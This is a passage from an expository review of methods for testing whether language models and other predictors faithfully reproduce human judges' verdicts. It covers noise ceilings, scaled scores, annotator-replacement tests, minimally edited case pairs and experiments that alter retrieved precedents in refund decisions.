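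Several estimators correct for this, but their results can differ widely. Inoshita compared them on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 people each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the uncorrected ceiling on accuracy was 74%, while a correction designed for small samples lowered it to 61%. The classifier under test was right 61% of the time, which is 13 points below the uncorrected ceiling but level with the corrected one.

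A second difficulty is that some disagreement comes from careless answers, and a method shouldn't be judged more favorably because carelessness lowered the ceiling. Gordon and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to address this with "disagreement deconvolution", which separated raters' stable opinions from noise and scored classifiers against each individual's stable opinions. Inoshita uses a related model in which each rater sometimes gives a random label. Removing the estimated noise raised the ceiling from 74% to 80%, but with some other estimators the correction lowered it.

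Depending on these choices, between 38% and 103% of the same classifier's errors appeared to be unavoidable. A share above 100% is impossible, and Inoshita rightly treats it as a sign of a problem with the estimate, not as superhuman performance. The only claim about GoEmotions that passed every check was that at least about a third of the errors are unavoidable.

The estimates agree much better when there are more raters. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which studies how people and language models understand abstract words, had a median of about 30 raters per word. The ceiling on correlation for abstract words was estimated at 0.924 with a split-half method and 0.941 from the intraclass correlation. The number of raters is probably not the only reason these estimates agree better, because correlations of averages are easier to estimate than the largest share among seven classes. Still, a researcher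 with three verdicts per case should report a range for the ceiling, and recruiting more judges for some of the held-out cases will narrow that range more than a better formula will.

### Scoring the distance from floor to ceiling

Once the ceiling is known, many researchers divide the score by it. This is misleading when the floor is high. Dividing the distance above the floor by the distance available avoids the problem:

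scaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A method's score can be calculated as (accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor), which is the formula for kappa with the floor in place of chance agreement and the ceiling in place of 1. In the survey study by Park and colleagues, the best method without fine-tuning was 72.8% accurate, the floor was 59.3%, and the ceiling, set by retest agreement, was 79.5%. The method's accuracy was 92% of the ceiling, but it covered only 67% of the distance from the floor to the ceiling.

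The highest score a method can reach is at least the retest agreement, r, and at most √r, however many answers a question has. Here √r is 89%, and the last column of the table uses that upper limit.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of retest figure | Distance from floor to retest | Distance from floor to 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% | 4% |
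| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% | 34% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% | 45% |

A method that uses no information about the individual scores 75% of the retest figure, and one that uses only their demographics scores 76%. The scaled scores make it clear that neither has learned much. Scores also depend on the choice of floor. With random guessing (35%) as the floor, the best method covers 85% of the distance to the retest figure, but most of that comes from information about which answers are popular.

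Scaled scores become unstable when the floor and ceiling are close together. With a floor of 75% and a ceiling of 80%, an error of two percentage points in the accuracy moves the scaled score by 40 percentage points. Researchers should therefore always publish the accuracy, floor and retest agreement alongside the scaled score, so that readers can check the calculation.

For ratings, a researcher can remove the floor by subtracting each question's average answer and measuring how well the method predicts what remains. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) did this in *Item-Mean Surrogates* for language models that predict individuals' answers in four public datasets. In all four, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale, so these models would have negative scaled scores. Ahn and colleagues also reviewed six earlier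 papers that compared predictions with individuals' answers across several questions, and none reported the average-answer baseline.

In one of the datasets, the same people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues estimated that 61.2% of the variance in people's departures from the average was stable, so no method could explain more than that. The language model explained 5.3%, or about 9% of the stable variance. It did far better on questions about support for policies than on the others. Both kinds of answer were about equally stable, so the lower scores on the other questions were not a result of people changing their answers.

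Corrections for noise can also go too far. On survey questions with ordered answers, the predictions in Park and colleagues' study correlated with people's answers at 0.64. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.74 after correcting for instability in both the participants' answers and the model's. A test of fidelity should correct only for the participants' instability, since a person who relies on the model gets its answers with all their noise. The difference is small here, because correcting for the participants alone gives about 0.73.

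### Standing in for a panel member

A developer who only wants to know whether a model can replace a person on the panel may not need to know the ceiling. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It requires at least three judges and, in most of their examples, between 50 and 150 cases.

The researcher leaves out one judge, say judge 7, and compares both judge 7 and the model with the other eight. Suppose six of the eight answer "allow" and two answer "refuse". If the model answers "allow" and judge 7 answers "refuse", the model is closer on that case because it matches six people and judge 7 matches two. If the model and judge 7 give the same verdict, they tie. The researcher counts how often each is at least as close as the other, then repeats this with each of the other judges left out in turn.

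Calderon and colleagues allow the model to be closer less often than the judge, because human judgments cost more. The margin is 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for trained raters and 20 for experts. The model beats a judge if a statistical test shows that it trails by less than the margin. It passes if it beats at least half of the judges, after a correction for running several tests.

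Suppose the model and judge 7 give the same verdict on 80 of 100 cases, the model is closer on 8, and judge 7 is closer on 12. The model's four-point deficit is clearly within a margin of 20 points but not clearly within a margin of 10, so the model counts as beating judge 7 only with the larger margin. Using the larger margin for experts makes sense if the aim is to save money, but it lets a model replace the most qualified judges while being further behind them.

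Calderon and colleagues tested six language models, including GPT-4o. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. They also prove that when the answers are categories, the best possible model under this test always returns the majority verdict. Passing is therefore evidence about shared judgments but doesn't show whether the model can predict a particular judge's verdicts.

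A model can also pass the basic test by always giving the most common verdict. Suppose the other judges' majority is "allow" in 90 of 100 cases. Judge 7 dissents in ten of those 90 and joins the majority in eight of the ten refusals. A model that always returns "allow" is closer to the other judges than judge 7 is in ten cases, and judge 7 is closer in eight, so the model beats judge 7 when the test allows a 10-point margin. If the other judges behave similarly, the model passes without having learned anything from the stored cases. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modification for such lopsided data, and a researcher can also check whether always giving the most common verdict would pass.

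In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to data in which different people judged different cases. Their test repeatedly draws three human verdicts per case, replaces one with the model's verdict, and measures chance-corrected agreement before and after the replacement. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most a tenth, so if human agreement is 0.40, it may fall no lower than 0.34.

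Omar and colleagues tried 18 language models on 20 datasets. Even with the best prompt for each, the models passed in only 95 of 201 combinations. Sometimes, however, agreement rose when a model replaced one of the people. On Scruples, a dataset of moral judgments, it rose from 0.38 to 0.45 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. One would expect this from a model that mostly gives the majority verdict, because that verdict matches a panel's members more often than they match one another.

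The permitted loss grows with human disagreement, so the test becomes too easy when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

### A minority at the ceiling

Ceilings and replacement tests can make a method that ignores a minority look acceptable. In the panel with equal numbers of 9 to 0, 7 to 2 and 5 to 4 splits, suppose judges 8 and 9 dissent in every case that isn't unanimous, and judges 6 and 7 join them in the 5 to 4 cases. A method that always returns the majority verdict reaches the ceiling of 78%. It matches judges 1 to 5 in every case, judges 6 and 7 in 67% of cases, and judges 8 and 9 in only 33%. A developer could truthfully report that no method with one verdict per case could score higher, even though the views of judges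 8 and 9 never affect the verdict in a contested case.

The calculation treats their dissent like random error. But judges 8 and 9 may be perfectly consistent, and a method that predicted them separately could be right every time. Omar and colleagues simulated a similar situation, in which a larger and a smaller group held different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed their test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated.

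One reply is to score a method on how well it predicts the spread of answers. A method that predicts seven "allow" and two "refuse" then does better than one that predicts nine "allow". Chance still limits the score, because a fresh panel's split varies. If five in nine people in the population would answer "allow", the share in a panel of nine differs from the population's share by 13 percentage points on average, so even a perfect prediction of the population's split will show an error of about that size.

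Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test, in which a model also fails if it makes the panel noticeably more uniform than people are. This catches a model that always sides with the majority, but it might still pass one that follows the majority with random errors added, because the errors would restore the usual amount of disagreement without representing anybody's views.

Scoring each subgroup separately is more direct, but the researcher has to know who belongs to which group and have enough judges in each. Omar and colleagues' version requires at least three verdicts per case from every group, so the researcher would have to recruit more people who share the outlook of judges 8 and 9.

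Each subgroup also needs its own ceiling. In Park and colleagues' study, the best method without fine-tuning was 5.2 percentage points more accurate for the political group it predicted best than for the one it predicted worst. Participants' retest agreement also differed by 5.2 points between political groups, so the method may have been less accurate for some groups only because their members changed their answers more often. When predictions used only demographics, the gap was 7.9 points, more than the difference in retest agreement can easily explain.

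These scores show which judges are overruled when a method gives one verdict for everyone, but not whether overruling them is acceptable. If an assistant must either give the legal advice or withhold it, some judges will be overruled whatever the method predicts. The developer then has to decide whether the majority should always prevail or whether some contested cases should get a different response, such as a general answer that more of the judges could accept.

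## Pairs of new cases that differ in one feature

A method can score well on held-out cases and still miss details that would change the judges' verdicts. On the legal panel, it might learn that the judges usually allow questions about rent and refuse questions about immigration, but not take into account whether the person asking is a minor. If few held-out cases depend on age, this omission will barely lower its accuracy. A researcher can test for such omissions directly with pairs of cases that are identical except for one feature. The judges and the method decide both cases in each pair, and the researcher checks whether the method's verdict changes when the judges' verdict does.

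### What an accuracy of 80% can hide

Suppose a researcher writes 100 pairs of cases in which the user is 35 in one version and 15 in the other, and the panel's majority verdict changes in 40 pairs. Suppose also that a method ignores age but matches the panel on every case with the 35-year-old. It gives the same verdicts for the 15-year-old, so it matches the panel on 60 of those cases. Its overall accuracy is 80% (160 of 200), although it misses all 40 changes.

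Another method is also 80% accurate but does consider age, and its errors on the two cases in a pair are independent. It gets both cases right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pairs in which the judges change their verdict. In pairs where the judges keep the same verdict, it changes its own whenever it gets exactly one case wrong, which happens 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time.

| | Ignores age | Independent errors |
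|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on single cases | 80% | 80% |
| Both right, 40 pairs where the judges change | 0% | 64% |
| Verdict changes, 60 pairs where the judges don't | 0% | 32% |
| Both right, all 100 pairs | 60% | 64% |

The last row gives pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which both of the method's verdicts match the judges'. The two rows above it give the rates of missed changes and false changes. A missed change is a pair in which the judges change their verdict and the method gets at least one case wrong, so the missed-change rates are 100% and 36%. A false change is a pair in which the judges keep their verdict and the method changes its own.

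Pair accuracy alone barely separates the two methods. Single-case accuracy equals the share of pairs with both verdicts right plus half the share with exactly one right, so a method that is 80% accurate on single cases has to have a pair accuracy between 60% and 80%. The method that ignores age scores 60%, and the other scores only 64%. The second method does better on pairs where the judges' verdict changes with age, but it loses much of that gain by predicting changes the judges don't make. Researchers therefore need to report the rates of missed changes and false changes separately.

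A method that chooses each verdict by coin flip gets both verdicts right in a quarter of the pairs where the judges' verdict changes, and it reports a false change in half of the pairs where their verdict stays the same. With only 40 changing pairs, a detection rate of 64% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

### Contrast sets

The method comes from research on language processing. Linguists have long compared words that differ in a single sound. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a general test for language models. They made small edits to test items from ten datasets, usually changing the right answer, and called each group of edited items a contrast set. Their main measure is the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. For sets of two, this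 is pair accuracy.

One dataset tests whether a model can tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The researchers changed a few phrases in the reviews so that, for example, a negative review became positive. BERT, an early language model, was right on 93.8% of the original reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones, and it got both right in 77.8% of pairs. If its errors on the two versions were independent, it would get both right in about 79% of pairs, so the second method in the example above is plausible. On a reading test with questions about numbers, another model's score fell from 79.9 on the original questions to 54.2 on the edited ones. It answered every question correctly in only 39% of the sets, each of which contained an original question and its edited versions.

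The edited items were harder for people too, but not by enough to explain most of the models' losses. Gardner and colleagues tested members of their own team who had not written the edits on four of the datasets. They scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited items.

As Gardner and colleagues point out, a contrast set can show that a method fails but not that it succeeds, because nobody can write every small edit. A method that responds correctly to the user's age may still ignore whether the user has already been sued. Edited cases are also harder to label for value judgments than for film reviews, because the researchers could tell for themselves whether an edited review was positive, but only the original judges can say whether a user's age changes their verdict.

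### Thirty reworded scenarios

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to moral judgments. Other researchers had reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes a single letter, to give it a different meaning. For example, they reworded a scenario in which somebody closes a lift door before an elderly neighbour can get in, making the neighbour an elderly mosquito.

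In the study, 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both versions. One of the models, Centaur, is Llama 3.1 trained further on about ten million human answers from psychological experiments.

People's average rating was −2.36 for closing the door on the neighbour and +1.22 for the mosquito. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were −3.47 and −3.28.

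| Predictor | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People's ratings of the originals | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0 |

People's own average ratings changed by 2.20 points. The bottom row shows the score from using people's ratings of the original scenarios as predictions for the reworded ones, which serves as a floor for this test. The two GPT models did no better than this floor, and the other two did slightly better. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the low correlations, because nearly 190 people rated each version, which puts the ceiling on the correlation for the reworded scenarios at about 0.99.

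The high correlations on the original scenarios are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all 30 scenarios are clearly good or clearly bad. A method that only sorted them into those two groups would also reach 0.99.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings come close to those of the example method that ignores age. If an average rating above zero counts as "ethical" and one below zero as "unethical", people's verdict changed in eight of the 30 pairs, though only barely in one of them. In a ninth pair, people's average for one scenario was exactly zero. Excluding that pair, GPT-4o-mini's verdict matched people's on 50 of 58 scenarios (86%), but it missed all eight changes.

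All four models are old, and newer ones may well account for the mosquito. People may also have misread some of the stranger rewordings. The average rating for helping a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection was +1.76, which suggests that many participants thought he was being helped across. An extension method that interpreted the sentence correctly would have lost points on it.

### Changes that move people's verdicts

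More realistic edits add a consideration that psychologists know influences people. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) starts from dilemmas in which a person can break a moral rule for a good reason. In one, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that took them. One variation states the benefits of breaking the rule (the killing could prevent further crimes), another describes the hostages' screams, and a third makes the hostages the reader's own family.

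Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 language models on up to 302 dilemmas and surveyed 132 people on 20 of them. The table shows how many percentage points more often people and GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the study, chose to break the rule after each change. The last column shows how closely the model's ranking of scenarios by size of shift matched people's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

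| Change | People | GPT-5.1 | Rank correlation of shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits spelled out | 8.3 | 5.3 | 0.06 |
| Suffering described vividly | 10.5 | 3.7 | 0.11 |
| Somebody close affected | 12.2 | 4.7 | 0.03 |

Nearly all of the models shifted in the same direction as people. GPT-5.1 shifted only about a third to two thirds as far as people did, though these amounts are only roughly comparable because people answered far fewer dilemmas than the models. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic generally shifted less than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more.

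Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model's answers can match people's on the unaltered dilemmas without shifting as people's do when the dilemmas are changed. GPT-5.1 matched people on 45% of the unaltered dilemmas, but the rank correlations between its shifts and theirs were near zero. OpenHermes, a small open model, matched people on only 35%, but its correlations were 0.52 for benefits and 0.61 for suffering.

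The survey is too small to support much of this comparison. Each person saw one of the four versions of a dilemma, so about 33 people answered each version. At that size, the human shift in a single dilemma has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points from chance alone. The shifts for spelled-out benefits varied between dilemmas by about that much, so they contain almost no information about which dilemmas move people most. For the other two changes, even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.7 with the survey's results. With 20 dilemmas, an unrelated method could score anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.45 by chance. The result for the average direction is solid, but it is still unclear whether any of these models responds to the same dilemmas as people.

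The size of a model's response is fairly easy to adjust. Sauter and Schirmer raised and lowered the shifts of a small Llama model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A developer could use this method to match people's average shift, but it would help much less if the model responded strongly to the wrong cases.

The way researchers measure a shift can also exaggerate the difference between people and a model. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 to assign blame for a fatal crash caused by either a human driver or an automated driving system. They compared the answers with those of 325 Chinese participants from an earlier experiment. GPT-4, like the participants, blamed the automated system more than the human driver, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference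 in blame between the two.

GPT-4's shift was nearly four times as large as people's when measured in standard deviations (0.99 against 0.27), but the gap was much smaller on the ten-point scale (0.71 points against 0.50). Most of the difference in standard deviations arises because GPT-4 gave nearly the same rating each time, and dividing by a small spread makes any shift look large. A test of fidelity should compare shifts in scale points or percentages of verdicts.

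If changing one feature shifts the method's verdict and the judges' verdict in the same way, that doesn't show that both verdicts rest on the same reasons. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, varied whether a doctor stayed silent about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models ranked the doctor's moral character across these versions in the same order as people did, but they described whistleblowers as more helpful and less self-interested than people did. The models' verdicts might differ from people's in a version where the doctor stood to gain from reporting.

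### Changes that should make no difference

An extension method also has to keep its verdict when a case is edited in a way the judges would consider irrelevant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* with 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote nearly 30,000 altered versions, and four other models decided who was at fault in each.

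Some edits were trivial, such as changing the weather or removing one sentence. Others retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's vocabulary. A third group added a persuasive remark, such as a claim that everyone the narrator talked to approved of what the narrator did. The table shows how often the model's verdict on the edited post differed from its most common verdict in three runs on the original.

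| Model | Three runs on the original not unanimous | Trivial edit | Retold story | Persuasive remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |

The first column of figures is the researchers' baseline for the models' own randomness. Because trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts on average and the baseline averages 8.3%, they treat the effect of these edits as largely random. But the baseline is too high for this comparison, because it counts a post if any of three runs differs, while each altered post was run only once. For a model that wavers between two verdicts, the comparable figure is between one third and two thirds of the published baseline. That is about 1% to 3% for GPT-4.1, so trivial edits did change some of its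 verdicts. For DeepSeek V3 it is about 4% to 9%, so randomness could explain the whole effect.

Retelling the story changed far more verdicts than randomness can explain. As with human judges, verdicts were least stable on doubtful cases. Verdicts that blamed nobody changed at least three times as often as verdicts that blamed the other party. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When he added that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him.

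These changes are false changes only if the original judges would have kept their verdicts, and they never judged the altered posts. Two reviewers checked 100 of those posts and agreed that all 100 preserved the central conflict. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that retelling a story can alter how intentional an act seems or how close the reader feels to the people involved. Forum members might also judge the man more harshly for his confidence. So the experiment shows that the models are sensitive to narration, but not that this sensitivity makes them less faithful to the forum.

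The instructions to the model must stay the same within a pair. On 100 unaltered posts, asking the model to explain before giving its verdict changed 22.8% of the verdicts, about as many as retelling the story did. Moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changed 22.5%.

Researchers should also count the verdicts that change in each direction. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added irrelevant text to posts from the same forum and tested for a net change in how often four models reached each verdict. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.2 3B showed no significant net change in how often they blamed or cleared the narrator. The added text could still have changed many of their verdicts, because ten switches to blame and ten away from it would cancel out.

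A method that never changes its verdict passes every test in which the cases differ only in a morally irrelevant feature. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes rewordings of an insider trading scenario that kept its moral content the same. The share of runs in which DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rule against insider trading varied by up to 70.7 percentage points between versions. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke it in 27,000 trials. They may have a stable disposition against insider trading, or they may have learned in training to recognise a well-known published scenario. Making the trade legal would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that only recognises the scenario would probably still refuse the trade.

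### Getting the judges' verdicts on both versions

The original judges need to decide both cases in a pair, but few of these experiments arranged this. Schröder and colleagues showed each person only one version of a scenario, as did Sauter and Schirmer, so both studies measured changes in the group's average, which can stay the same while individual judgments change. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), the same people rated three versions of each of 100 situations: the original, one with a positive emotion added and one with a negative emotion added. Most models rated actions as more acceptable with positive emotions and less acceptable with negative ones, but only one of the human raters showed both effects.

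When judges see both versions side by side, the difference stands out, and some may change their verdict because the difference seems to be the point of the question. Others may keep their verdict to look consistent. The researcher can reduce both effects by putting the versions in separate sessions, mixing them with other cases, and having half the judges start with each version. Showing each version to a different half of the panel avoids both effects, but then the researcher can't tell which judges would have changed their verdict.

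Changing one feature of a case often implies changes to others. A 15-year-old who asks for legal advice probably has less money than a 35-year-old, may live with parents, and may be unable to sign a contract. The judges might respond to one of these implications and the method to another. Chu and colleagues asked participants how much to blame the driver for the human crash, but how much to blame the driving system and its manufacturer for the machine crash, so some of the extra blame for the machine crash may have been for a company. Edits can also change the length of a case, as when Sauter and Schirmer's added descriptions of suffering raised the average from about 36 words to 49.

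A researcher can state the implied facts in both versions, such as that the user lives alone and earns a wage, or write further pairs that vary only those facts. The model under test should not write the edits, because its edits might favour differences it already detects. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left Gemini out of their comparison because of a related concern that models may respond differently to their own text.

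Finally, a judge can give different verdicts on the same case. On contested choices between kidney patients, people gave their usual answer about 86% of the time. If judge 7 does the same and the answers are independent, two identical cases will get different verdicts 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. Suppose the user's age changes judge 7's usual verdict in 40 of 100 pairs. The researcher will then see about 45 changes, about 14 of them noise, and will miss about ten of the 40 real changes. Even a perfect method, which always predicts the usual verdict, will match both of the judge's answers in only 74% of the pairs.

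Some pairs should therefore consist of the same case twice, for both the judges and the method. W is the share of these identical pairs in which the verdict changes, and B is the share of edited pairs in which it changes. The formula for separating errors from changes of mind, (B − W) / (1 − 2W), also estimates how often the edit really changed the verdict. With B at 45% and W at 24%, it gives about 40%, the true figure. To find which changes are real, the researcher has to ask about each version more than once. Taking the most common of three answers per version reduces the share of spurious changes from 24% to about 10%.

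Asking the nine judges three times about both cases in 100 pairs requires 5,400 verdicts, more than the 4,500 they gave originally. If the judges can't repeat every pair, the researcher should choose the ones to repeat at random. Repeating only the pairs in which a verdict changed would remove many of the spurious changes but miss the real changes that noise had hidden. The pairs with hidden changes would still count as unchanged, so a method that correctly changed its verdict in them would be marked as making a false change.

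## Experiments that alter the stored cases

Paired cases show how a method responds to a change in the new case. A researcher can also keep the new case the same and change the stored cases to see what the method takes from them. The method might infer from the verdicts which details mattered to the judges, as they would presumably want. It might instead copy the verdict of the most similar-looking stored case, or respond to the stored facts regardless of the verdicts.

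*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that decide refund, warranty and claim requests. Each prompt contained a written policy, three past cases and a new request. The researchers changed either the verdicts or the facts of the past cases and measured how often the model approved the new request.

### A complaint about hot water

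In one request, a guest asks Airbnb for a refund because the hot water in a rental runs out after about ten minutes of showering. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences, so the request is hard to decide.

The researchers wrote six near-copies of the original request to serve as past cases. Three have facts that warrant denial, such as a shower head that sprays slightly to one side, or guests who used up the hot water by leaving a tap running for an hour. The other three have facts that warrant approval, such as no hot water at all during a winter stay. The table shows how often DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the original request in six attempts.

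| Facts of the three past cases | Verdicts shown | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| No past cases | – | 3 of 6 |
| Call for denial | DENY | 0 of 6 |
| Call for denial | APPROVE | 6 of 6 |
| Call for denial | none | 6 of 6 |
| Call for approval | none | 0 of 6 |

The model followed the verdicts when it saw them. When it saw the past cases without verdicts, its judgments moved in the opposite direction from the verdicts those cases deserved. For example, when the past cases involved guests who had no hot water at all, it dismissed having only ten minutes of hot water as a minor inconvenience.

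Yao and colleagues measure these two responses separately:

label effect = approval rate with three APPROVE verdicts − approval rate with three DENY verdicts

facts contrast = approval rate next to unlabelled cases that deserve approval − approval rate next to unlabelled cases that deserve denial

They calculate the label effect for each set of facts and average the two. A positive label effect means the model follows the recorded verdicts. A negative facts contrast means deserving past cases make the model less likely to approve the new request.

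### Two effects that nearly cancel out

The full experiment had 65 requests under nine policies. The researchers paraphrased these policies from those of organisations such as Airbnb, eBay and the US tax authority. These are DeepSeek's approval rates.

| Facts of the three past cases | DENY shown | No verdicts shown | APPROVE shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for denial | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |
| Call for approval | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

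Changing DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 44.6 points in the first row and 33.6 in the second, for an average label effect of 39.1 points. The facts contrast, calculated from the column without verdicts, is about −24 points.

The two effects work against each other when the past cases were decided correctly. DeepSeek approved 40.0% of requests presented with correctly approved cases and 32.1% of those presented with correctly denied ones. A researcher who tested only correctly decided cases would find a difference of about eight points and might conclude that DeepSeek barely uses past cases.

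Warning the model about the recorded decisions reduced the label effect but did not eliminate it. In a separate run, the effect was 39.0 points with no warning, 29.1 when the model was told not to rely on the decisions, and 21.8 when it was told that some of them might be wrong and that the written criteria are decisive.

The label effect also depends on how similar the cases are. When DeepSeek saw near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect was only 6.3 points and not statistically significant. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) found a shift of similar size in 12 models that judged many items in one conversation. A run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts on other items moved the next verdict about five points towards the earlier ones, and the shift was about twice as strong when the model was unsure of the item.

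In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also found that written rules do little to counter wrong verdicts on similar cases. They had models sort political texts into categories, using written definitions and similar texts that people had already categorised. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.806 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. After the researchers changed the categories on the example texts, it scored 0.430 with the correct definitions still in the prompt and 0.402 without them.

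### Results for seven models

Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with three Claude and three GPT models. They also wrote a second set of near-copies, because those in the first set often differed from the request in ways that mattered under another rule. For example, one of the deserving Airbnb cases involved a host who cancelled. The second set changes only facts relevant to the rule that makes the request a close call. The table gives both effects in percentage points, with "n.s." for results that were not statistically significant.

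| Model | Label effect, first set | Label effect, second set | Facts contrast, first set | Facts contrast, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.1 | 51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1 (n.s.) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28.2 | 31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 11.0 | 23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (n.s.) | −3.6 (n.s.) | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.3 | 36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
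| GPT-6.1 Terra | 3.8 (n.s.) | 2.3 (n.s.) | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (n.s.) | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

The smaller models follow the recorded verdicts. Opus and Sol, the largest in their families, show no positive label effect, and Sol moves slightly away from the verdicts with the second set. The facts contrast is negative for all six Claude and GPT models with both sets.

The researchers chose the requests because DeepSeek had approved them in one to three of four attempts, so many may not have been close calls for the other models. If a model gives the same answer to a request nearly every time, the verdicts have little room to change it. But this can't be the main reason the verdicts didn't sway Opus and Sol, because changing the facts of the same past cases moved the two models' approval rates by up to 41 points.

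Opposite shifts can also average out to nearly zero. With the second set, APPROVE verdicts made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20. Some of these shifts must be due to chance, since Opus decided each request only six times with each verdict.

### When correct precedents lower agreement

The result most relevant to fidelity comes from a test closer to normal use. Yao and colleagues put all 780 near-copies in a store with their correct verdicts, and they used a keyword search to pick the three most similar cases for each request. To score the decisions, they had three people judge 40 of the requests using only the written policy. The three reached a shared answer of "approve" or "deny" on 39.

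Correctly decided past cases lowered agreement with this human answer by 19.7 points for Opus (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 30.8) and 15.4 points for Sol (6.0 to 26.5), compared with no past cases. Sol matched the human answer 94.9% of the time without past cases in the main experiment, so a drop that large would raise its error rate from about 5% to about 20%.

The stored facts are the most likely cause, because neither model follows the verdicts much. Sol also agreed with the human answer less often whenever it saw past cases without verdicts. Reversing every stored verdict raised Opus's agreement by 12.0 points, but it still agreed less often than with no cases. The researchers don't explain the increase. Reversing the verdicts lowered agreement by 23.9 points for DeepSeek, which does follow them.

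Correct examples can mislead models in simpler tasks too. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 example sentences, each correctly labeled positive or negative. They then edited the examples to reverse their meaning and changed the labels to match. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on unedited sentences fell from 96.4% to 56.9%. But the largest recent models were almost unaffected, so Opus and Sol probably have a different weakness.

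Yao and colleagues' result does not show that correct precedents usually do harm. Each request had as many near-copies that deserved denial as near-copies that deserved approval, so the verdicts on the most similar cases gave little indication of the right answer. In an ordinary collection, similar cases more often share a verdict. The models also had the written policy. With the policy alone, Sol matched nearly all the human answers, so adding past cases could hardly raise its score but could easily lower it. Chen and Zhang did find gains from precedents, but the precedents in their study were binding.

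### Two explanations for the facts contrast

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is discriminative inference, in which the model notices what the new request lacks compared with the deserving cases and treats that lack as a reason to refuse, whether or not the rules do. The second is a contrast bias, in which strong cases raise the model's standard for approval, much as a good job applicant can look mediocre after several outstanding ones.

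DeepSeek's facts contrast was −24.6 points for requests that the human annotators would approve and −25.0 for those they would deny. The drop in the first group counts against the idea that the model reacts only to differences that matter under the rules, since a request that deserves approval lacks nothing essential. But both explanations allow for reactions to irrelevant differences, so both predict a drop in each group. The estimates are also imprecise, with confidence intervals about 30 points wide.

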